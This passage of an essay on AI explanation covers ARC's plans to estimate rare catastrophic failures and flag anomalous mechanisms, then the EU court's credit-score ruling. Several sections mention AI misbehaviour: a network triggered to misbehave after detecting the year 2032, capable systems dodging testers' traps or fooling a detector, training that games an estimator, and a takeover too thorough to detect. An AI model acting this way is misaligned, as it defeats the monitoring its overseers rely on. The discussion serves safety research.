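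Wilkenfeld thinks the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and there is plenty of data. The usual reason is that anyone can convert a description from one such language to another by adding a translation manual, whose length does not grow with the data. For a large network, the manual may add negligibly to the total length, but for a circuit that takes 45 bits to specify, it would be far longer than the description itself. Even with a large network, two rival explanations might differ by less than the length of the manual, so the choice of language could decide which scores better.

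The 23 bits cover facts about the circuit but not De Morgan's laws, without which those facts are just a list. *Evaluating Explanations* makes this dependence explicit by defining an explanation's length relative to a background theory. It also distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that these measures may rank explanations differently, and they consider it an open question which one suits neural networks.

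### The interpreter's concepts and aims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that the best explanation is always relative to an interpreter. One of their two reasons is that interpreters start with different concepts and expectations, and find different kinds of explanation easy. An electronics student can use the 23-bit account immediately, while someone who doesn't know De Morgan's laws might do better with a few worked examples.

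The other reason is that people want explanations for different purposes. If the circuit controls an alarm, its owner may only need to know that one half always negates the other, so the alarm will never switch off. An engineer who wants it to sometimes switch off needs to know about particular gates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that a neural network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". They add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough for steering a network, but guaranteeing that it is safe may require a very exact one.

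The argument is convincing about which explanation is best, but it does not show that an account explains nothing until somebody has a use for it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that it does. In the same paper, they require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be ontic, meaning that they must refer to real things inside the network. The owner and the engineer want different accounts of the alarm, but both accounts have to be true of the same gates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly argues that whether a network carries out a given algorithm depends on the network, while whether the algorithm is a good explanation depends partly on the goals, knowledge and limitations of its users.

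The interpreter in this argument need not be human. A computer program also has a fixed set of operations, limited time and a task to perform, and an account that suits it might not suit any other interpreter. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers explanations of this kind, which may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the networks they explain.

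## Explanations of neural networks written for an algorithm to read

ARC expects the structure inside neural networks to be generally far too complex for anyone to understand in full. It therefore plans to write explanations in a formal language and have a program use them to work out how the network behaves. ARC calls its aim "full, algorithmic understanding", as opposed to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* justifies leaving people out on practical grounds, because finding an explanation that humans can follow is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all.

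### Failures too rare to find by testing

Suppose a water company wants a neural network to control the chemicals in a city's supply. A second program, the detector, labels each of the network's orders catastrophic or harmless. The company wants to know how often the network will give a catastrophic order. It could estimate this by sampling, which means running the network in many randomly chosen situations and counting the catastrophic orders. But if the true rate is one in a billion, ten million runs will almost certainly produce none.

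A rate that low may still matter. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more likely when conditions change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing may also fail with a highly intelligent system, which may not fall for the traps its testers set (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

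ARC illustrates the alternative with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. For the water company, these could be that an order sets a dangerous dose, switches off the alarm and locks the operators out. Say each happens once in a million runs, and the explanation shows that they are independent, so that one of them happening makes the others no more likely. The rate of catastrophe is then

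10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

Finding this by sampling whole catastrophes would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. At a million runs a second, that is three seconds instead of more than 30,000 years.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. A network trying to poison the city would do all three things together, and the true rate could then be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Seeing no coincidence in three million runs would be weak evidence against this, because only about three would be expected even at that rate. The explanation has to show from the network's inner workings that nothing links the three conditions.

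### The matching sampling principle

ARC has a conjecture about how good such estimates can be, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It involves a network, an explanation, a program that uses the explanation, and a tolerance for error:

- M<sub>θ</sub> is the network with the detector attached, and θ is the list of its parameters. It takes a context c and an input x, both strings of bits, and returns a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.
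- π is the explanation of the network.
- G is the estimator, the program that reads π.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time to produce it.

The conjecture is that every network design has an estimator G that works for all networks of that design. Whatever the parameters θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which G meets three requirements at every tolerance. First, its running time is at most a fixed multiple of

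(1/ε²) × the time M<sub>θ</sub> takes to run once

Second, its error satisfies

E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)]]

Here E<sub>x</sub> and E<sub>c</sub> are averages over random inputs and contexts, and Var<sub>x</sub> is the variance of the network's output across inputs. Third, G must be "mechanistic", which ARC does not formally define.

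Sampling already meets the first two requirements. With ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. Averaging 10,000 random runs gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance, and G must do at least as well. The limit on length is loose enough that a network with a billion parameters could have an explanation a few billion numbers long, which nobody could read.

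ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, which left a loophole. If the company only ever asks for the overall rate of catastrophe, π can consist of that rate and G can copy it, giving a perfect estimate even though π explains nothing. ARC's remedy is to ask about a context chosen at random. In the water company's case, c could be the weather, the state of the reservoirs and the readings from every pump, and G would estimate how often the network gives a catastrophic order under those conditions. A hundred bits of context allow more than 10<sup>30</sup> different questions, so π is too short to list the answers.

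### Reasoning from structure

ARC roughly defines a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the network's behaviour from its structure and never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the ones it has examined. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but G tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs as 1 but keep assuming an average of 0 for all the others until π provided a structural reason to revise that estimate.

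This prevents the mistake that worries ARC most, which is trusting a network because it has behaved well so far. It looks perverse, though, and with a poor explanation the result could be much worse than sampling. ARC also forbids the estimator to trust any part of the network because of its past behavior, since a single neuron's good record in tests is no more reassuring than the whole network's.

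Some behaviour has no structural reason. A network might ignore all but the first ten bits of its input and happen to output 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten bits matter, and leave G to try the combinations one by one. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that G match sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

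An estimator that meets ARC's requirements would pass something like de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility, because it would predict how the network behaves in new contexts without relying on a sample of its behaviour there. On an epistemic account that accepts non-human readers, π would therefore be an explanation even if only G could use it. Unlike the larger mind that might follow the brain simulation, G would be a program that people could test. But it would be a very limited reader, because it would answer only the questions people gave it, and only with numbers.

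### Where the explanation comes from

So far, the conjecture is only that π exists. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an explaining program runs alongside the training program, tracks every adjustment to the network, and builds π as the network is trained. The explaining program may take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, safe training would require twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

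Studying the finished network may not be enough to explain it, which is a reason to watch its training too. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible amount of study reveals anything about it except what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, neither a person nor an efficient program could recover the original method, even with full access to the weights. The history of its training might be the only usable record of why it works.

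The estimator G also cannot always confirm that π is true. ARC's example is a training program that tries many random networks and keeps one that happens to behave very oddly. The explaining program can detect this and record it in π, but it has no short proof, so G has to accept the claim without checking it. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the second version of the principle guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, whether or not G can check each claim. Making every explanation checkable would multiply the permitted running time by the length of θ, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. If the company ever has such a file, its managers will be unable to read it and their software may be unable to verify it, so their confidence would have to come from the method that produced it.

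### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about untrained networks with random weights, in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, given its weights.

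Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, made up of quantities called cumulants, and works out how each layer changes them. It never runs the network. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones measure how much values vary and how they vary together, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The random inputs follow a bell curve exactly, so their cumulants above second order are zero. Tracking higher orders through the layers takes more computation but, in wide networks, gives a better estimate.

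Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. This holds when n is large enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but experiments on a more common kind of network agree with it. In networks with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

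The method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues made the last step of each network output whether a value exceeded a threshold, which they set high enough that the value seldom did. Using about as much computation as 5,700 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. With the same computation, sampling would nearly always produce no such event and give an estimate of zero.

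The method does worse on deeper networks. Its advantage over sampling was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and ten- to a hundredfold with four, but with eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

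The much larger limitation is that the networks are untrained, and so do nothing useful. In a random network, the low-order cumulants capture nearly everything that affects the average. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the estimator would need π to identify them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step from each stage of training to the next still to come. The result shows that a program can predict a network's behaviour from its weights, but it is not yet evidence that an unreadable explanation can help a program do so, because the explanation π is empty for random networks.

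ARC has since turned the problem into a public contest, run with the company AIcrowd, in which entrants estimate the outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers. They may use any method, although ARC strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling. The first phase had closed by 18 August, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the contestant skye_nygaard (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than random sampling's on 50 networks, using the same fixed set of inputs for every network. A single entry doesn't refute ARC's expectation, but this one shows that choosing test inputs well can beat random sampling without explaining why the network behaves as it does.

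### Trained networks with up to 432 parameters

For trained networks, the best evidence comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC says that an explanation of a trained model "amounts to a mechanistic estimate" of how well the model does the task it was trained for. The researchers spent most of their time on networks that read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest.

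| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full understanding, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, and an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | The jobs of some neurons, but no estimate that competes with sampling |

A person can follow the analysis of the smallest network. Its behaviour divides all possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the network multiplies each number by a fixed weight and compares the results. In four regions, the weights differ in a way that favours the right answer. In the other two, the weights should be equal but differ by up to about one part in 2,000, which explains the rare mistakes. The researchers could then write a perfect version by hand. But the number of regions grows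 exponentially with the network's depth, so checking them one at a time soon becomes infeasible.

ARC worked out what five of the 432-parameter network's 16 main neurons do. One, for example, roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others do the same but leave out one recent number. This gave the researchers an idea for their own network, which has 22 main neurons and is right 99 per cent of the time. They learned a good way to find the second-largest number, partly by studying the trained network, but could not derive how often the trained network would succeed. The owners of the brain simulation, by contrast, could predict everything but understood almost nothing. A person can understand much of a network that ARC would call unexplained, and if ARC succeeds, a program will be able to explain networks that no person understands.

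The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of its larger AlgZoo models. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, its executive director, Paul Christiano, agreed that explaining them would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied with an exact calculation of the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, but the code is private, so other researchers cannot check whether the method takes less compute than sampling or works on similar networks.

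### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network. People found the puzzling facts of mathematics and physics by hand, and have mostly been able to explain them the same way. Training now finds far more complicated behaviour automatically, and Christiano hopes a similar automatic search could find the explanations. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

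He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. These are the judgements of one person, who chose to lead the project, but AlgZoo gives no reason to think they are too low. Getting from a network with 32 parameters to one with trillions would take a method that scales, not more months of study by hand.

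The odds are only about whether the explanations will ever exist. Whether people could use them to oversee an AI system depends on what the overseer is trying to do.

### Using the estimate of a rare failure

Unreadable explanations are best suited to estimating the rate of a rare failure. The water company wants a number, which people can read without understanding π. If the estimate were one catastrophe in ten thousand orders, the managers would know to keep the network away from the pumps, and the engineers would know to look for the cause. Even a rather unreliable estimator would be useful for that.

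A reassuring estimate needs much more support. If G puts the rate at one in a billion, the company can't confirm it by sampling. It could check G on more common failures and find it accurate every time. But concluding that G is also right about the rare ones would mean assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, an assumption ARC forbids in G itself. Wu and colleagues could compare their main estimates with about 17 billion sampled runs because their networks were small, and they also had a theorem. A company with a large trained network couldn't make such a comparison and would have no theorem.

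The estimate is also reliable only if the definitions behind it are sound. ARC accepts that a network more capable than the detector could make a catastrophic order look harmless. The estimate is also an average over a range of situations, and nobody can specify exactly which situations a city's water supply will face. ARC has ideas for learning that range from real data but has spent very little time on them.

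ARC's larger goal is to train networks to minimize the estimated rate of catastrophe. Training could then lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes as well as by making the network safer, so ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate even when networks are trained to lower its estimates.

### Flagging an unusual mechanism

A second use of these explanations is to raise an alarm when a network produces a normal-looking result in an abnormal way, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Daniel Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that detecting strange events inside a network will warn people before it acts against them.

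ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with an AI model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In all the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there, and the explanation π traces the model's predictions to light reflecting off a stable object. Suppose the model then predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond after a break-in. If π still accounts for the prediction, the diamond is probably safe. If it doesn't, the model may be predicting an image of a fake left by the thief, and the system should raise an alarm. The camera image would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at it.

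People can respond to an alarm without reading π, but they need to know what the alarm means. Suppose the first hard frost in thirty years reaches the water company's reservoirs, and the network arrives at a sensible dose but triggers the alarm because it relied on a calculation it never used in training. An operator has to decide quickly whether to override the network, and an unreadable explanation doesn't help with that decision. The alarm would be a useful reason to pause and investigate by other means, but operators would learn to ignore it if it went off in every cold spell.

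This is still mostly a hope. One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activity inside language models. These worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried. They thought such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses.

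### Deciding whether to deploy

Someone has to approve the network before it takes over the pumps. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* argues that even a complete account of the network's workings would not tell that person what they need to know. The weights determine which calculations take place, but not which of them matter to people. If the managers have told the network to keep costs down and it doses the water at the legal minimum, it may have served them well or followed their words too literally. Which is true depends on what they meant, what they would have said about an outbreak of illness upstream, and who drinks the water. The weights contain none of that information, and a mechanism can be summarised accurately in endless ways.

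A defender of ARC can reply that π does not have to pick out what matters, because people do that when they ask the question. They need to grasp only the question, the program that checks the answer, and the verdict. Christiano describes asking how likely a chess program is to win from a given position. The word "trying" will never appear in the output, he says, but the probability will be lower in games where the program isn't trying. For a system that might be seizing control, one could ask how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong.

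Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on roughly these terms in November 2026. They understood the statement and trusted Lean's kernel to check the proof, so they did not have to follow its 17 million lines. ARC is still far from that position. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, but "catastrophic" has no exact definition, and a detector used in place of one may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, while G may have to accept parts of π without checking them. G's verdict is also an estimate, which could be badly wrong even if everything has worked as designed.

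The reply therefore answers the objection only where people can put what they care about into a question with a definite answer, such as "Will this order raise chlorine above the legal limit?" rather than "Is the network doing what we want?" Christiano concedes that his question about an investigation would miss a takeover so thorough that no investigation could detect it, and that pointing a program at the hidden causes of what people observe still needs philosophical work. An ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

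In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that the person approving a system must understand the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why the decision has been framed in that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these, and should also record what they do not grasp and whether that matters.

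A director of the water company could meet this standard without reading π, but would have to know what the detector counts as a catastrophe, which situations the estimate covers, how G has performed on similar networks, and what would raise the estimate. The contents of π would go on the list of things not grasped, with a reason why that is acceptable. In 2026 nobody could honestly give that reason, because no estimator has a record on trained networks of any useful size. Barrett and colleagues have tried their method only on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about the dangers of AI, and nobody has yet taken the tests they devised.

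### Answering for the decision

The director may later have to defend the decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that in much of what passes for human oversight, someone approves an output without understanding it. For instance, some coding assistants ask a person to allow or refuse a command whose consequences the person can't realistically judge in the time available. Lumbroso wants every important choice to include a record of the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the person thought about the choice before approving it.

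He describes what happened without such records in Virginia courts, where judges received risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes and could depart from them. They did so in racially patterned ways, but they did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. A statistical study of many cases revealed the pattern only later, and there was no guarantee that anyone could examine the grounds for a particular sentence.

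The director can meet Lumbroso's condition by saying, "I would have refused if the estimate had been above one in ten million." That statement is definite, and an inspector could run G again to check whether the estimate was below that threshold. The inspector could also challenge the threshold, the detector or the choice of situations. All this concerns the approval, for which the director is responsible, and none of it requires reading π.

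Readable explanations are not always better for the purpose. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People can't be persuaded by the contents of a file they can't read, though an impressive number attached to it might persuade them. According to Lumbroso, later studies found that people judged better when they had something they could check, such as a source.

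The company will find it harder to answer for what the network does once it is running. Suppose the network orders one bad dose, a family falls ill, and they ask why it chose that dose on that day. The company can rerun the network with a different sensor reading and see whether the dose changes, but it could do that without π, which is meant for questions about thousands or billions of cases. The director can explain why the company trusted the network and show that the estimated risk was tiny. But if the reason for the dose is recorded only in π, the director cannot pass it on to the family, even if the law entitles them to an explanation.

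## The European court ruling on explaining a credit score

European law entitles some people to an explanation when an automated system makes a decision about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled on what such an explanation has to do. The case began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

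### A refusal and an answer that did not fit it

An Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her how it had used her data. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what she already had was a trade secret.

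According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B told a woman that, in calculating her credit score, it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand the score. D&B added nothing, and the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already told her enough.

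CK went to court again, and this time the court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought D&B should hand over the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract based on the profile it received.

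The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person may ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". D&B had only supplied a score, but the CJEU had held in 2023 that producing a score counts as making the decision if another company relies heavily on it.

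The judges noted that translations of the GDPR differ in their word for "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful" and the Polish one a word meaning "important", while the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. The information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The judges therefore held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. D&B had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in a form CK could easily understand.

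D&B could not satisfy this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data D&B had used. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. They added that a company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

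A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. They did not decide whether CK should get her phone contract. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court has to settle the dispute.

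### Later decisions and Article 86

The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling. Several cases about credit scores followed. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent. In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics a bureau uses in its calculations are not personal data. A man who wanted to see the statistics linked to his age and address could not demand them as data about himself. The court left open whether a bureau must disclose them as part of the logic of its decision.

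The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), the organisation that used an AI system, called the deployer, must on request give a person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a human made the decision based on the system's output.

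The Act's right to an explanation covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except for the second item, critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The family that fell ill after a water company's network set a bad dose therefore could not rely on it. The right also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so CK would still have to use the GDPR.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every part of the Act that lawmakers had not postponed took effect. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. So someone refused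 a loan today may have a right to an explanation from users of high-risk systems before any lending system legally counts as high-risk. Even after 2027, the Act will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, so an old scoring system could stay outside Article 86 for years.

### One refusal, several why-questions

The GDPR makes the adequacy of an explanation depend on what the person needs to do with it. Pragmatic accounts of explanation do something similar, and van Fraassen's is the most precise about how. D&B treated its formula as a trade secret, so suppose instead that a bureau rates each applicant from 0 to 100 on three things and combines the ratings like this:

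score = 0.6 × address + 0.2 × age + 0.2 × time at address

Applicants need 50 points. A woman rated 20 for her address, 80 for her age and 50 for her time at that address scores 12 + 16 + 10 = 38. The bureau rejects her, and she asks why.

For van Fraassen, her question has three parts, which he writes as

Q = ⟨P<sub>k</sub>, X, R⟩

P<sub>k</sub> is the topic, in this case that the bureau rejected her. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives she has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason she is asking for. An answer says that P<sub>k</sub> is true, rather than the other members of X, because of some fact A. For the answer to be correct, P<sub>k</sub> and A must be true, the alternatives must be false, and A must stand in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives.

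If she is asking why the bureau rejected her instead of accepting her, the answer is her address. A rating of 40 for the address would have brought her score to exactly 50, whereas a perfect rating for either of the other items would have left her below 50. But she may be asking why the bureau rejected her and not her grandmother, who has the same address and scores 52. Then the answer is her grandmother's age and many years in the flat, which both get top ratings. Both answers come from the same formula, and someone who had only the formula would have to work out which answer she wanted.

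CK's own case contains a similar contrast, since the judges said that D&B would have to explain any difference between her actual profile and the result it had told her about. In the invented case, equal weighting would give the woman (20 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 50 points, enough to pass. She scored 38 rather than 50 because the bureau gave her address three times the weight of each of the other two items.

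The relevance relation matters just as much. She may want to know how the calculation led to a rejection, or why the bureau gives addresses so much weight. The formula explains only the first. Explaining the second would require facts such as how often people in her district leave bills unpaid. The Austrian court said that kind of statistic was not personal data, but without it she would find it hard to argue that her address deserved more than 20.

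Van Fraassen also judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether other answers do better. "Because you scored less than 50" is excellent by these tests, since it is certainly true and makes rejection certain. But the applicant learns almost nothing from it, so the relevance relation has to exclude it.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no limits on this relation. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, and the relation they have in mind is astrological influence, a true statement about the positions of the planets counts as an answer. Van Fraassen could reply that science decides which relations are worth asking about, but then the asker's interests no longer settle what is relevant. The CJEU's standard avoids this problem because it requires an explanation of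 the procedure *actually applied*. CK's purposes help determine which facts D&B should tell her, but they cannot make something relevant that played no part in her score.

### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein starts from the act of explaining. A person explains something by saying or writing words that they believe correctly answer a question, intending to make it understandable by getting the audience to know that the answer is correct. Achinstein then treats an explanation as a combination of what the person said and the kind of act they performed, because the same sentence can explain on one occasion and do something else on another. For example, "The battery was flat" may explain why someone was late for work, or serve as an excuse.

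On this account, a company is not explaining when it sends a customer forty pages of algebra merely to comply with an order, expecting her not to understand them, but a statistician there is explaining when he sends the same pages to a colleague to show how the scores are calculated. Nor would the company be explaining if it told a customer about equal weighting without believing what it said, however clear the sentence was.

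Under Achinstein's definition, a person explaining something must try to be understood but need not succeed. The CJEU requires more, since a sincere but baffling letter would not satisfy the GDPR. Achinstein deals with this in his account of what makes an explanation good, which depends on what the audience already knows and what sort of answer would be appropriate for them. The GDPR's requirement of concise and plain language is much like this, since it specifies what a good answer to CK must be like.

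Angela Potochnik argues that the audience helps determine an explanation's content, so communicating it involves more than putting a finished explanation into simpler words. In her view, an explanation must depict what in the world is responsible for the thing it explains and be able to create understanding in its audience. Most events depend on so many factors, related in so many ways, that no one can decide which to include without considering who wants to know and why.

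The bureau's formula illustrates her point. The rejected woman needs to know about her address. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether the weight on addresses disadvantages people from some ethnic groups, and the bureau's own analysts may want to know which kinds of applicant the formula scores inaccurately. These patterns are all real features of how the formula scores people. None is a simplified version of another, and none appears in a complete list of the steps that led to the number 38. This may be why the judges rejected both the bare formula and a description of every step.

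Potochnik's view is harder to apply when different audiences need the same explanation. Both the Vienna court and CK had to know whether D&B's account was true, but the expert needed the formula to check it, and CK might not have been able to follow the formula. Under the ruling, CK is entitled to an account she can understand, and a court or authority can demand the details that the company wants to keep secret.

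### Whether the formula explains the score

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher would say that the formula already explains the score. In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), they apply four standard accounts of scientific explanation, including Hempel's and those based on causes and mechanisms, to neural networks. They argue that a network's behaviour can be explained under all four, just as a natural phenomenon can. The explanation of a more complicated network may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

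The argument seems at least as strong for a credit formula. The woman's score of 38 follows by arithmetic from the formula and her three ratings, much as Hempel wanted an event to follow from laws and circumstances. With ten thousand ratings, the arithmetic would take longer but be just as valid, so it would be odd if the added ratings stopped it from being an explanation.

Andrés Páez replied in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024). XAI stands for "explainable AI", the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs clear to people. He disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues that the four accounts apply to deep neural networks, and he thinks that what the field calls explanation has little in common with scientific explanation. People who ask for explainable AI want to understand the system, so he would rather call the goal "understandable AI". He measures understanding by what people can do, such as use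 the system successfully and draw correct inferences about it. By that measure, CK would gain almost no understanding from ten thousand terms, whether or not we call them an explanation.

If D&B had sent CK the formula, both sides would agree that she had what determined her score but did not understand why she got it. The CJEU's wording is compatible with both views. The judges said that a formula is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation", which could mean that it is no explanation or that it is one she could not use. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as working on one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. In their terms, the GDPR would require D&B to interpret its formula for CK.

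Páez seems right about what CK needed, and telling her that she already had an explanation would be little comfort. But an account she could understand would still have to describe the formula and D&B's use of it accurately, and without those details nobody could tell an accurate summary from a false one. Erasmus and colleagues are therefore right not to disregard the complicated version, even if calling it an "explanation" stretches the word.

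Their focus on complexity misses one obstacle. The woman rejected by the invented bureau could understand in a minute how its three-term formula turned her ratings into a score of 38, and still not know why her address counts for so much or why anyone should judge her that way. A law of nature may have no further reason behind it, but people chose these weights, or the procedure that set them, and could change them.

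### Contesting a decision and understanding it

The CJEU judges an explanation by whether it enables someone to contest a decision. This cannot be a test of explanation in general, because people also try to explain things that involve no decision to contest, such as a drained battery or the zeros of the zeta function.

Even for credit scores, being able to contest a decision is different from understanding it. CK might persuade a human reviewer by showing ten years of paid phone bills, without knowing how D&B scored her. Another customer might understand the calculation perfectly and find nothing to contest. The ruling is therefore evidence about what companies owe people, but only weak evidence about what explanations are. Although both provisions use the word "explanation", Article 86 has a different purpose and requires different content, namely the role of the AI system and the main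 elements of the decision.

The case does support a more limited claim by defenders of pragmatic accounts. Once the purpose of an explanation is fixed, they can say why some true and complete descriptions are bad answers. The ontic account has no obvious way to do this. On that account, whatever in D&B's system produced the score explains it, and the formula correctly describes that. A defender of the ontic account could agree that D&B owed CK a better description than the formula, but would have to appeal to her needs to say why the formula was a bad one.

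The explanation must also be understandable to an ordinary customer with no technical training. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, thought a company need not disclose information so technical that only experts could understand it. A file that only an algorithm can read would be useless to the customer, although the company might use it to prepare an account she could follow.

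### Simple answers that are false

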